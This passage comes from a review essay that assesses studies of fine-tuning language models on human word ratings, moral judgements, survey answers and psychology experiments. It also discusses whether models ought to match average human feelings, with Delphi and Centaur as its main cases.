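The Dutch ratings used for training covered only the senses, but the resulting model's motor ratings improved too. On the motor scales alone, its agreement with people's similarity structure rose from .105 to .345. Its correlation with human ratings of hand and arm action reached .68, but the paper gives both .14 and .51 as the starting value, so the size of that gain is unclear.

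Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that sensory and motor knowledge are connected in the model, but there are simpler explanations. The prompts for the two kinds of scale are nearly identical, so the model could have learnt how people use a scale from 0 to 5 to rate how strongly they experience something. Sensory and motor ratings may also overlap in people, because things we touch are often things we handle. A model might then do fairly well on the hand ratings by repeating its touch ratings.

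A good control would predict people's motor ratings from their sensory ratings with a simple formula. If the formula did as well as the model, we would not need to suppose that the training had improved the model's knowledge of action. Even if the model did better, we would not know whether training on sensory ratings helps with the other agency-related ratings, goals and needs, which have much less to do with the body.

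### Did the model's internal representations change?

Wu and colleagues measured only the model's answers. The "representations" they write of reorganising are lists of ratings that the model gave when prompted, so the study shows a large gain in what this report calls response alignment. They couldn't measure representational alignment directly because GPT-4o-mini is a commercial model whose internal vectors outsiders can't inspect.

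Their main argument for reorganisation is that training changed which words the model rated most like people. For each word, they computed the distance d between the model's ratings and people's, and converted it to a similarity of 1 / (1 + d). Training on English ratings raised the average similarity from .16 to .41, which roughly corresponds to the typical error per scale falling from about 1.6 points to 0.4. But the ranking of words by similarity before training had almost no correlation with the ranking afterwards (−.05).

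They conclude that the training corrected the worst errors instead of improving the ratings of every word equally. They may be right, but the same result could arise if the training removed most of the original error and left small, haphazard mistakes. The result also reveals little about what happened inside the network, because a model could produce the same pattern by learning a new way to turn unchanged internal vectors into numbers, much as a probe does.

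Measuring a model's internal vectors can give quite different results from prompting it for ratings. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) identifies one direction for valence and one for arousal in a model's internal vectors. Across the 44,728 words in Mohammad's lexicon, positions along these directions correlated with people's ratings at .71 for valence but only .23 for arousal. GPT-4o's prompted arousal ratings had reached .81 on an earlier version of the lexicon. The models and methods differ, but the contrast shows why a study of ratings can't replace a study of internal vectors. With an open model, researchers could measure both the vectors and the ratings before and after fine-tuning.

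### From questions to ratings

Training on multiple-choice questions barely improved the model's ratings. On five of the 11 scales, the model trained this way did no better than the untuned one. For touch, its correlation with people's ratings rose from .32 to .53, while training on English ratings raised it to .83. On the motor scales, the match between its similarity structure and people's rose only from .105 to .140. Wu and colleagues conclude that the form of the training task is critical, and that exposure to human judgements isn't enough.

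However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task's form. The model trained on English ratings saw 32 times as many examples. The questions also differed in content, with about 70% concerning vision and none concerning action or the inner body. Three of the five scales that didn't improve were for the foot, the mouth and the inner body, which the questions hadn't covered. Hearing and smell are better evidence of a failure to transfer, but they had only 100 questions each, including those held out for testing.

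Researchers could turn the same ratings into questions to separate the effect of format from that of content. If people rate *thunder* 4.8 for hearing and *carpet* 0.6 (invented numbers), researchers could ask the model which of the two people experience more strongly by hearing. A model trained on thousands of such pairs would get the same information as one trained on the numbers. If it still rated words badly, the format would be the cause.

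Wu and colleagues tested whether training on questions improves a model's ratings. They report no test of whether training on ratings improves its answers to questions, which matters more for chatbots. Success in one direction wouldn't guarantee success in the other.

Conde and colleagues note in their guide that fine-tuning prompts can leave out the ends of the scale and even the definition of the property, because the model learns from the feedback what the researchers want. A model could then learn to produce the right numbers without linking them to the word "familiarity" or "valence" in other contexts, so the training might transfer poorly. Keeping the definition in the prompt and varying its wording might help, but Conde and colleagues don't test this in the guide.

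### Beyond rating words

No published study seems to have fine-tuned a chat model on human ratings of single words for valence, arousal, dominance, socialness or morality and then tested what else changed. Plisiecki and Sobieszek's model only outputs ratings, so it can't show whether such fine-tuning generalises. Wu and colleagues' gains don't settle this either, because they were on scales that the untuned model rated badly, and valence leaves much less room to improve.

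The closest work trains a model to write with a requested emotion. Kim (2026), in *VA-DPO*, describes the request as a point, with one number for valence and one for arousal. A separate model scores each candidate text on both, and its distance from the target is

distance = √[ (valence − target valence)² + (arousal − target arousal)² ]

Suppose the target is mildly sad but calm, with a valence of .35 and an arousal of .20 on scales from 0 to 1. A text scored at .40 and .25 is .07 away, and one scored at .75 and .60 is .57 away. If the gap between two distances exceeds a set margin, the pair goes into the training data with the closer text marked as the better one. Kim then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, to make the model favour the better text:

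loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B)) ] )

A is the better text and B is the worse one. The current model gives them probabilities π(A) and π(B), and the original model gives them π₀(A) and π₀(B). σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls as π(A)/π(B) increases relative to π₀(A)/π₀(B).

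On Llama 3.1 8B, this brought texts on average 33% closer to the target than stating the target in the system prompt, and 25% closer than giving examples. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, didn't change. So training on affect scores can change whole texts without obvious damage to other abilities. But Kim's aim is to control what the model writes, and a model that can write sadly on request has not necessarily learnt what people find sad. The study doesn't test whether the model's unprompted reactions became more human.

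Earlier work gave models word ratings as input and tested whether this helped on other tasks. In *Enriching Language Models with Visually-grounded Word Vectors and the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Kennington (2021) used the Lancaster norms as a model's input vectors for words, instead of training the model to predict them. Kennington also tried vectors derived from photographs. The first experiment evaluated ELECTRA, a small language model, on three language tests.

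| Word vectors in ELECTRA | Recognising paraphrases (accuracy) | Judging grammar (correlation) | Resolving ambiguity (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .730 | .449 | .563 |
| Lancaster norms | .708 | .390 | .535 |
| Norms and photographs | .792 | .459 | .563 |

The norms alone made ELECTRA worse on all three tests. Adding photographs helped with paraphrases, but this doesn't show that the norms contributed. In a second experiment, a model answered questions about pictures. The norms slightly improved one of four measures of how well it ranked possible answers and slightly worsened the other three. The photographs produced clearer gains.

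Later papers describe these results more favourably. *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022) cites Kennington among studies in which adding the norms improved language models, and *Words that make SENSE* (2026) refers to "competitive performance". The experiments offer little support for adding the norms by themselves. They also used small, older models, so they are weak evidence about how ratings would affect a modern chatbot.

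*Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* raises a problem that better training on single words can't solve. Even when *lemon* means the fruit, it brings different sensations to mind depending on the sentence. Peeling a lemon involves the hands, for example, while other mentions of one may not. The paper therefore provides ratings of ambiguous words in context. Similar ratings of the feelings that words evoke in context would be a useful test for a model trained on isolated words.

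## Does training on moral judgements, surveys and experiments generalise?

Whether an action is wrong usually depends on the situation, which ratings of single words leave out. Researchers have therefore also trained models on people's judgements of short scenarios, their survey answers and their choices in experiments. This training usually makes models better at predicting the kind of answer they were trained on, even for new scenarios and questions. There is less evidence about the models' open-ended writing, and the results are more mixed. Some apparent gains in moral judgement are misleading, because a model can score well by giving the most common human answer every time.

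### Moral labels

An early and widely used source is ETHICS, a set of over 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It covers five kinds of judgement:

- **Commonsense morality:** whether the narrator of a scenario did something clearly wrong
- **Justice:** whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable
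- **Duties:** whether an excuse for refusing a request is reasonable, or whether a responsibility follows from a role such as teacher
- **Virtues:** whether a trait such as *honest* fits a character's behaviour
- **Pleasantness:** which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it

The last task, which the researchers call utilitarianism, is close to a valence rating for whole situations. The model gives each scenario a score U, and training minimises

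loss = −log σ( U(more pleasant) − U(less pleasant) )

where σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows in the right direction.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear cases rather than dilemmas. Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers dropped scenarios with low agreement. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only those with at least 95% agreement.

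The table shows accuracy on two of the tasks. The hard test leaves out many examples that a model could get right from superficial cues. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt, and the other models were fine-tuned.

| Model | Commonsense, normal test | Commonsense, hard test | Pleasantness, normal test | Pleasantness, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 86.5 | 48.7 | 73.4 | 44.9 |
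| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 63.4 | 79.5 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1 | 59.0 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| GPT-3, no fine-tuning | 73.3 | 66.0 | 73.7 | 64.8 |

Fine-tuned models did well on new scenarios like those in training, but much of the gain disappeared on the hard test, where BERT-base did no better than guessing. GPT-3's performance fell far less, and it beat all the fine-tuned models on hard commonsense questions. This comparison may overstate GPT-3's advantage, since the kind of filtering used to make the hard test tends to pick out examples that fine-tuned models get wrong. Even so, the fine-tuned models had evidently relied a good deal on cues that have little to do with morality.

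RoBERTa's pleasantness scores show the same weakness. It rated winning $100,000 as more pleasant than winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. The models were also poor at recognising moral disagreement, unsurprisingly, since their training data contained only clear cases. When the best model was given a clear case and a scenario that had split Reddit voters, it was less certain about the contested one only 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All of these models are far behind current ones, so the results are better evidence of how such training generalises than of how well today's chatbots make these judgements.

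Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) allowed for more disagreement in *Social Chemistry 101*. They asked workers in North America to write rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", about everyday situations, and collected 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations. Several rules can apply to the same situation. One rule for punching a friend who stole from you is that injuring people is unacceptable, and another is that it is OK to want revenge.

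Workers also labelled the rules on 12 dimensions, including the moral foundation involved, how good or bad the action is, and how much social pressure people feel about it. The "agency" label differs from the agency-related ratings of words because it only separates things people do from things that happen to them.

Forbes and colleagues fine-tuned several models to write rules for new situations, and people rated the rules' relevance from 1 to 3. T5, a Google model, averaged 2.77, and the largest GPT-2 averaged 2.65. Copying a rule from the most similar training situation scored 2.00, and a random rule scored 1.20. The same GPT-2 trained without pre-training scored only 1.35, so fine-tuning mostly taught the model to use what it had already learnt from ordinary text.

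The models were worse at writing a rule to match requested labels. GPT-2 scored .51 out of 1 for matching the requested judgement of how good or bad the action was, compared with .27 for random rules. It scored .79 for matching the requested moral foundations, only slightly above the .75 for random rules. This dataset and ETHICS later became training data for Delphi, a system that answers moral questions.

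### Moral judgements and brain activity

A model can predict moral labels without processing the scenarios as people do. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between the two. They fine-tuned four BERT-type models on the commonsense part of ETHICS, on brain scans, or on both. The scans came from an earlier experiment in which people read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated them on a four-point scale. Models fine-tuned on the scans were trained to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions.

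To measure similarity to the brain, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from a model's internal vectors, then correlated its predictions with held-out scans. The table shows the average correlations.

| Model | Untuned | Tuned on moral labels | Tuned on labels and scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | .217 | | .213 |
| RoBERTa-large | .173 | .145 | .156 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | .271 | .266 | .273 |

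No form of training significantly improved the match. Adding scans did not consistently improve accuracy in predicting moral labels. The best RoBERTa run reached 91.8% on the normal ETHICS test with labels alone and 91.4% with labels and scans. On average, adding scans raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered DeBERTa's by 11.2, but accuracy in individual runs ranged from chance level to over 90%, so these averages mean little.

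Training therefore greatly improved response alignment but did not measurably improve representational alignment. The measure may have been too crude to detect an improvement, however. The models predicted activity in brain regions linked to moral reasoning no better than activity in visual regions, which the researchers had included as a control, so the correlations were not specific to moral judgement.

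### Fairness and the most common answer

ETHICS avoids questions that divide people. *Fair Like Us?*, by Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), studies such a question, whether a share of some treasure is acceptable. In each version, you are one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one example, you value your share at $73 and the whole treasure at $236, so you get more than a quarter of the value. Some versions ask whether you find your share acceptable, and others ask whether you would keep it or swap with another pirate. Keeping it counts as judging it fair. The human data consist of 1,500 answers from 150 people.

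Untuned models were mostly stricter than people. When a share was worth less than a quarter of the total value but one more item would have brought it to at least a quarter, people judged it fair 48% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, did so less than 1% of the time.

Han and colleagues then fine-tuned Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, and Gemma 3, with 27 billion, on 1,190 of the human answers. They tested both on 310 answers about other divisions. The table shows the percentage of human answers that each model matched. The last column shows the score for always giving each question's most common human answer, which is the highest possible score for a model that gives one fixed answer per question.

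| Question | Phi-4 before | Phi-4 after | Gemma before | Gemma after | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable? (own share visible) | 55.7 | 78.7 | 32.8 | 70.5 | 88.5 |
| Acceptable? (all shares visible) | 27.4 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 84.9 |
| Acceptable? (others' valuations too) | 5.7 | 64.2 | 37.7 | 64.2 | 79.2 |
| Keep or swap? (all shares visible) | 80.6 | 88.1 | 70.1 | 16.4 | 88.1 |
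| Keep or swap? (others' valuations too) | 60.7 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 17.9 | 66.1 |
| All questions | 46.0 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 49.7 | 81.4 |

The tuned Phi-4 answered "yes" every time in the second and third rows, so it may have learnt less about what people find acceptable than its scores suggest. Most people accept most shares, so always answering "yes" brought it within about five points of the best possible score in the second row without distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma probably did the same, since its scores after tuning are identical to Phi-4's in those two rows. On the keep-or-swap questions, Gemma lost 54 and 40 points. Han and colleagues attribute this to confusion, but don't show which answers it gave.

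Phi-4's low starting score also exaggerates its gain. In the third row, a model that always said "no" would have scored 35.8%, so Phi-4's 5.7% before training suggests that many of its answers weren't a valid "yes" or "no". Part of the improvement may come from learning the answer format.

An invented example shows how to detect this kind of imitation. Suppose people accept 80 shares and reject 20:

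| Model | Right on the 80 accepted | Right on the 20 rejected | Overall accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 80 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Judges by the size of the share | 65 | 15 | 80% | 78% |

The two models have the same overall accuracy, but averaging their success rates for accepted and rejected shares gives them different scores. ETHICS reduces the problem differently, by having workers write one scenario with a clearly wrong action and one without, so that neither answer dominates.

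Phi-4 may have learnt slightly more than its answers show, because Han and colleagues apparently recorded only its most probable answer. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 95% for a large share and 55% for a small one would answer "yes" to both, even though its probabilities reflected the difference. The researchers blame the small amount of data and don't conclude that fine-tuning can't work.

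### Survey answers

One way to stop a model from settling on the most common answer is to train it on how many people gave each answer. Jo did this with the same small Llama model and American opinion questions as in the temperature test, minimising

loss = −Σ P(answer) log Q(answer)

where P is the share of people who gave an answer and Q is the model's probability for it. Asked about government spending on education, 54% of respondents called an increase a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, 8% a lower priority, and 4% opposed it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these shares. Training only on the most common answer would instead push its probability towards 100%.

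Training reduced the average distance from people's answers on new questions from .22 to .13. Changing the temperature alone reduced it to .17, so the model learnt something beyond spreading its probability more evenly.

Jo then trained separate models on each of eight topics, such as religion, gender and the environment, and tested them on the others. Training on one topic improved the answers on nearly every other topic. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. But Jo compared these models only with the untuned one. Much of the improvement across topics could come from flatter answer distributions, which may also explain some of the survey results for models trained on word associations. Comparing the models with a temperature-adjusted model would show how much of the improvement comes from this flattening.

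The training didn't noticeably change the model's answers to open questions. Jo asked eight, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and compared 100 replies to each from before and after training. Only two or three of the questions concerned opinions, so the test could easily have missed a change. The model also did worse on MMLU, a general knowledge test, perhaps because learning to spread its probability over the letters A to D made it less decisive when only one letter was right.

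A second model had the opposite pattern. Jo trained it on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. Its general knowledge score rose, but it cut off about a third of its stories too early and told jokes without the punchline. These side effects probably occurred because the training answers were only a few words long. Word associations are even shorter, so training a chatbot on them could cause the same problems.

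The surveys touch on moral issues, but Jo reports no separate results for moral or emotional questions.

### Social science experiments

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a much larger dataset, with 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. The participants formed nationally representative samples of Americans, unlike the volunteers in most word-association studies. Each training example describes a person (age, gender, race and other details) and includes what they read, a question and their answer. In one experiment, participants read a headline about young people's lack of savings and rated how worried they were about the economy.

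The researchers trained models on 170 experiments and tested them on the other 40. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 14B. Individual accuracy is 100% minus the average error, with the error measured as a percentage of the scale. Distance measures how far the model's spread of answers is from people's, so lower is better.

| Prediction method | Individual accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen | 72.9% | .205 |
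| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.5% | .151 |
| DPO | 74.0% | .181 |
| Untuned GPT-4o | 72.9% | .174 |
| Every answer equally likely | 61.2% | .203 |
| Resampling the human answers | | .125 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought the distribution of answers 26% closer to people's, but made the predictions for individuals worse. Matching the distribution can conflict with predicting individual answers. Suppose that people answer 2, 3 and 4 equally often on a five-point scale, and nothing about them predicts who gives which answer. A model that always says 3 is off by two-thirds of a point on average, for an accuracy of 83%. A model that picks 2, 3 or 4 at random reproduces the distribution but is off by eight-ninths of a point on average, for an accuracy of 78%. The second model is better for simulating a survey, despite its lower accuracy on individuals.

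DPO improved individual accuracy slightly. Its training data paired each person's real answer with a different answer that someone else gave to the same question, which teaches the model how people differ.

The 26% gain is measured against a weak baseline, since untuned Qwen was no closer to people than a model that treats every answer as equally likely. Still, on experiments the model had never seen, fine-tuning closed about two-thirds of the gap to the resampling benchmark, which measures how much the human answers vary by chance.

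Results were far better when the model had trained on part of the same experiment. For new conditions, such as a different headline followed by the same question, fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights reduced the distance by up to 71%. But the model had already seen how people answered that question under other conditions, and many experimental treatments change answers only a little, so copying the earlier answers might do nearly as well. Kolluri and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their main scores also treat each condition separately, whereas experiments are usually run to find the difference between conditions.

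Some of the questions are about feelings, such as worry and satisfaction with life, and others are about attitudes towards political opponents. The main results pool all the questions, so they don't show whether predictions of feelings or moral views improved.

### Centaur

The most ambitious project of this kind is *Centaur* (2024), which Binz, Akata and colleagues present as a model of human thinking in general. They described 160 psychology experiments in plain language and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. The experiments covered memory, learning, gambling and other kinds of decisions. They trained the model to predict only the participants' choices, not the instructions.

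The table shows each model's average loss (−log p) on the choices people made, so lower is better. Psychologists designed the models in the last column for these particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
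| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | |

A score of 0.44 means a typical probability of 64% for the choice the person made, and 0.58 means 56%. The gains on new tasks are about as large as those on new participants. The slot-machine test is less new than it looks, because the training data included versions with more than three machines. The training data did not include any logical reasoning, however.

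Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six tasks that its training data did not cover, including moral decision-making. They report that it predicted people's choices well in all six, while untuned and smaller models did not do so consistently. This is the most direct evidence that training on other kinds of choices can improve predictions of moral ones. The task was to predict what participants chose, so the result doesn't show that Centaur's own advice would be more humane. The main analyses include no affective ratings.

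Centaur's internal vectors also predicted brain activity better than untuned Llama's did, in scans of 94 people doing a learning task. Karpov and colleagues had found no such improvement for moral judgements, but their models had fewer than a billion weights and far less training data. The scans used to test Centaur also came from a type of task in its training data, though with different stories.

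*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a 2026 critique, raises theoretical concerns about Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. It points out that the proposal treats reproducing human behaviour as a sign that the model and people think alike. But two systems can give the same answers by different means, as Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate with sorting algorithms. Centaur's main tests also include a participant's earlier choices in its input, so it could do well partly by continuing patterns in them.

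Binz and colleagues' results make it less likely that Centaur merely continues patterns. In three tasks, it behaved much like people even when it had only its own earlier choices to go on. In a game where participants had to predict another player's moves, it was right about human players 64% of the time but about artificial ones only 35% of the time, as in the original human study. These results don't establish that Centaur reaches its choices as people do. For moral judgement, that question is entirely open, because the brain data came from a learning task.

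### Instruction and preference training

Preference training is probably the largest use of human behavioural data in AI so far. It is meant to produce better answers, but it also affects how much a model resembles people.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 models to see which features predict human-like concepts. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more similar to a third, and turned the choices into vectors. They then measured the share of variation (R²) that these vectors explained in vectors based on people's choices. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor. With other features held constant, its estimated effect on R² was .135 for objects and .235 for 213 emotion words. The result for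 emotion words suggests that ordinary chatbot training may already bring out some of the affective knowledge that researchers hope to add with word associations.

The evidence is correlational, and part of the effect may come from the test itself. A base model that represents *joy* and *delight* much as people do can still answer the question badly because it is trained to continue text. Consistent with this, models that scored higher on an instruction-following test also had more human-like concepts (r = .68). FastText, which follows no instructions, matched people notably well when the researchers used its vectors directly. Comparing successive training stages of the same model gives better evidence than comparing unrelated models, but the researchers could do this for only a few model families. In those, supervised fine-tuning and DPO both seemed to help.

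More human-like concepts needn't mean more human-like opinions, which base models predicted better than chat models in the study by Suh and colleagues. One reason may be that preference training exaggerates majorities. In the standard theory of RLHF, the optimal model satisfies

new odds = old odds × exp(k × reward gap)

where the odds compare two answers and k is the strength of the training. Suppose that a model starts out giving two views equally often, and that 60% of raters prefer the first and 40% the second. If the rewards equal these shares, the gap is .2. With k = 10, the model gives the first view 88% of the time, and with k = 30, 99.8% of the time. A modest majority among raters has become near-unanimity in the model.

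In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers, for example one that favours personal freedom and one that favours the group. They trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out.

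More surprisingly, the models gradually lost the ability to take the other side when told to. They also lost the ability to recognise which answer expressed that side, so refusal explains only a small share of the failures. Further training on recognition questions raised both abilities in Llama from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its new default. But the recognition questions were worded much like the instructions to take a side, so part of the recovery may be specific to that wording.

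Dierking and colleagues trained their models only on multiple-choice questions, but the effects also reached free-form answers. Jo found no such change, which differences between the studies could explain. Dierking and colleagues trained larger models to favour one side consistently, then asked open questions about the same values. Jo trained a smaller model to spread its probability over several answers, and most of Jo's open questions were unrelated to the training. Dierking and colleagues also isolated one value at a time, whereas companies train commercial chatbots on many goals at once, so the losses in those chatbots may be smaller.

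Dierking and colleagues propose to limit the effect by choosing a target mix of views in advance and penalising the model for departing from it. In the example above, with a 50:50 target and a moderate penalty, the minority view would never fall below 45%, however large k became. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the mix of views on one value closer to its target while the model learnt to favour one side of another value. They leave open whether the method also preserves the model's ability to argue for either side on request.

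## Should a model match average human feelings and moral judgements?

Most of the studies above treat a closer match with people as an improvement. This is a descriptive standard, which compares a model's responses with what people actually feel and judge. A normative standard compares them with how the model ought to respond. If people's average reaction to the word *immigrant* is prejudiced, a model that matches it does well by the descriptive standard and badly by the normative one. Some uses require a match, but for most others a model needs to predict people's reactions without reproducing them in its own responses.

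### The case for matching

Xiang and colleagues warn that a model without people's feelings and experience of bad things might misjudge how severe a harm is, even if it answers direct questions correctly. Their data suggest how this could happen. Only people responded to *vomit* with words such as *gross* and *smell*, while only Llama responded with words such as *stomachache* and *hangover*. If a student says they vomited in front of their class, a model with Llama's associations might explain how to settle a stomach and miss the humiliation. This is a guess, because Xiang and colleagues didn't test whether a model's associations affect its conversations.

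Misjudging a culture can cause similar mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite a model that suggested drinking wine after Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer. They argue that general-purpose models tend to default to the norms of the English-speaking majority, which makes some replies insensitive in other cultures.

These arguments support training a model to recognise how people react, but not to share their reactions. A nurse can see that a patient finds a procedure degrading without finding it degrading too. Simulating people requires a model to reproduce their reactions, including mistaken ones. If people fear a rare side effect more than a common disease, a researcher testing a vaccine leaflet wants the model to make the same mistake, because a model that weighs the two risks correctly will mispredict how people respond.

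### Prejudice in the associations

Xiang and colleagues spread moral scores through the human and Llama word-association networks. *Immigrant* scored −0.62 in the human network and 1.1 in Llama's, and *homosexual* scored −0.55 and 1.03. Training Llama on the human associations might therefore make it less favourable to both groups.

The scores are weak evidence of prejudice, though, because both words are close to neutral, as *abortion* was. Xiang and colleagues also rescaled each network's scores with a method that usually begins by subtracting the median. If they did so, a score just below zero means only that a word is slightly less positive than the network's median word.

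*Black* was one of people's most frequent responses to both *prejudice* and *racism*, but Llama gave it to neither. Most people who gave this response were probably thinking of the victims of racism, but the data don't record their reasons. A model trained on these pairs learns that the words are associated without learning who is prejudiced against whom. Deleting the pairs would also cause a problem, because a model that doesn't connect racism with Black people will understand racism badly.

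Liu and colleagues accept that training on associations could reinforce stereotypes. They therefore propose putting each culture's training in a small LoRA adapter, which developers would switch on only in that culture's settings, using the untuned model elsewhere. They also suggest letting users opt in, checking replies for stereotypes and having the model abstain when it is unsure, but they tested none of these safeguards. They say they aim to reflect cultural norms accurately, "not to promote or endorse them".

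Adapters would stop one country's norms from spreading to another, but they wouldn't protect people from prejudice in their own country. If the American associations contained a bias against immigrants, the American adapter would apply it in the United States, where those immigrants live. Liu and colleagues' best reply is that leaving the model untuned also favours somebody's norms.

### Delphi and the judgement of the crowd

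People's shared moral judgements could be wrong even if they were free of prejudice. Researchers have debated this mainly in relation to Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, and the Allen Institute for AI put it online, where anyone could ask it questions.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi in full in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They took a version of Google's T5 already trained to answer commonsense questions and fine-tuned it on 1.7 million moral judgements. Most came from *Social Chemistry 101*, with smaller shares from ETHICS and two other datasets. Delphi replies to a short description with a verdict. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

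On new examples from the same datasets, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples in its prompt. Part of this lead probably comes from Delphi having learned the datasets' conventions. GPT-3, an older model, scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with them, which is higher than GPT-4's score without examples.

The public soon found worse failures than one would expect from these figures. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi, and that its website carried a disclaimer within days. Delphi also labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but $15 billion as wasteful.

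Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that better accuracy wouldn't fix the basic problem. They compare Delphi with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a true weight that anyone could check, and the guessers' errors largely cancelled out. Moral questions have no such check, and a whole population can err in the same direction. In parts of Europe, a majority holds hostile views of Roma people, and a model trained on that majority's judgements could learn to treat the hostility as moral.

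They also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes what people think. A survey of how many people condemn an act is descriptive, but the output "it's wrong" is a judgement about what the user should do. Nobody is clearly accountable for that judgement, since the crowdworkers don't know about it or control it. People change their moral views through argument, which Delphi can't take part in.

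Some of Delphi's verdicts aren't about morality. Its verdict on drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy is "it's bad", which is health advice. Matching people's verdicts also doesn't reveal the principles behind them, as *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) points out. Someone who judges acts by rules and someone who judges them by results can agree that killing four people is worse than killing one, but disagree about whether killing one is ever acceptable.

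In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi's purpose is descriptive. They say that it represents mainly educated, white American crowdworkers, that they don't endorse all of its judgements, and that it isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. To defend learning from examples, they cite the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgements of particular cases and looking for patterns. This leaves less room for the researchers' own values than choosing a few principles in advance. Rawls later added that principles of justice and popular judgements should each correct the other. Jiang and colleagues agree, and call Delphi only the first half of such a system.

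Delphi's developers tested whether it affirms 38 human rights for each of 213 groups, with statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". It failed on 1.3% of the 8,094 combinations, most often for poor, homeless and other disadvantaged people. Changing "have" to "should have" cut the failures to 0.2%, so some of them may reflect how the world treats these groups rather than Delphi's judgement of how they should be treated. The developers then had people correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from its public website, many of them about race, gender or other identities. Retraining on these corrections lowered the failure rate to 0.7% with "have" and 0.1% with "should have".

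The second attempt added explicit rules, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert. For a request such as "mass genocide for greater good", the system collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase, on paraphrases and on parts such as "mass genocide", along with verdicts from the rules. It looks for the largest set of verdicts that don't contradict one another, then takes a majority vote within that set. In choosing the set, it gives Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase and its paraphrases three times the weight of the others. This raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on difficult questions from the public but lowered it by 2.0 on ordinary ones.

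Correcting the crowd with principles means accepting that the crowd can be wrong, so Jiang and colleagues concede a good deal. Someone still has to choose the principles, and Jiang and colleagues say that using Gert's rules doesn't mean endorsing them. Their answer to the charge that Delphi prescribes rather than describes is weaker. A reply such as "most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this wrong" would be a description that anyone could check, but "it's wrong" is not such a description. In one of their experiments, Delphi picks the most morally positive sentences for a story-writing model. Its verdicts shape the story without readers seeing them, which makes them even harder to dispute.

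### Whose average?

Suppose that half of a study's raters give *church* a valence of 8 and the other half give it a 2. The average is 5, the same as for a word like *pencil* that everyone finds neutral. A model that matches the average treats *church* as neutral, a reaction that none of the raters had.

The average also depends on who takes part. Neither the Small World of Words volunteers nor Delphi's crowdworkers represent the general population. Liu and colleagues note that their national averages may hide regional, social and demographic differences within the United States and China.

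Training on individual responses, as De Deyne and colleagues did, preserves more of the disagreement between people. A model could learn to answer *church* with *holy* on some runs and *boring* on others, in roughly the proportions that people do. It still couldn't predict how a particular user would react.

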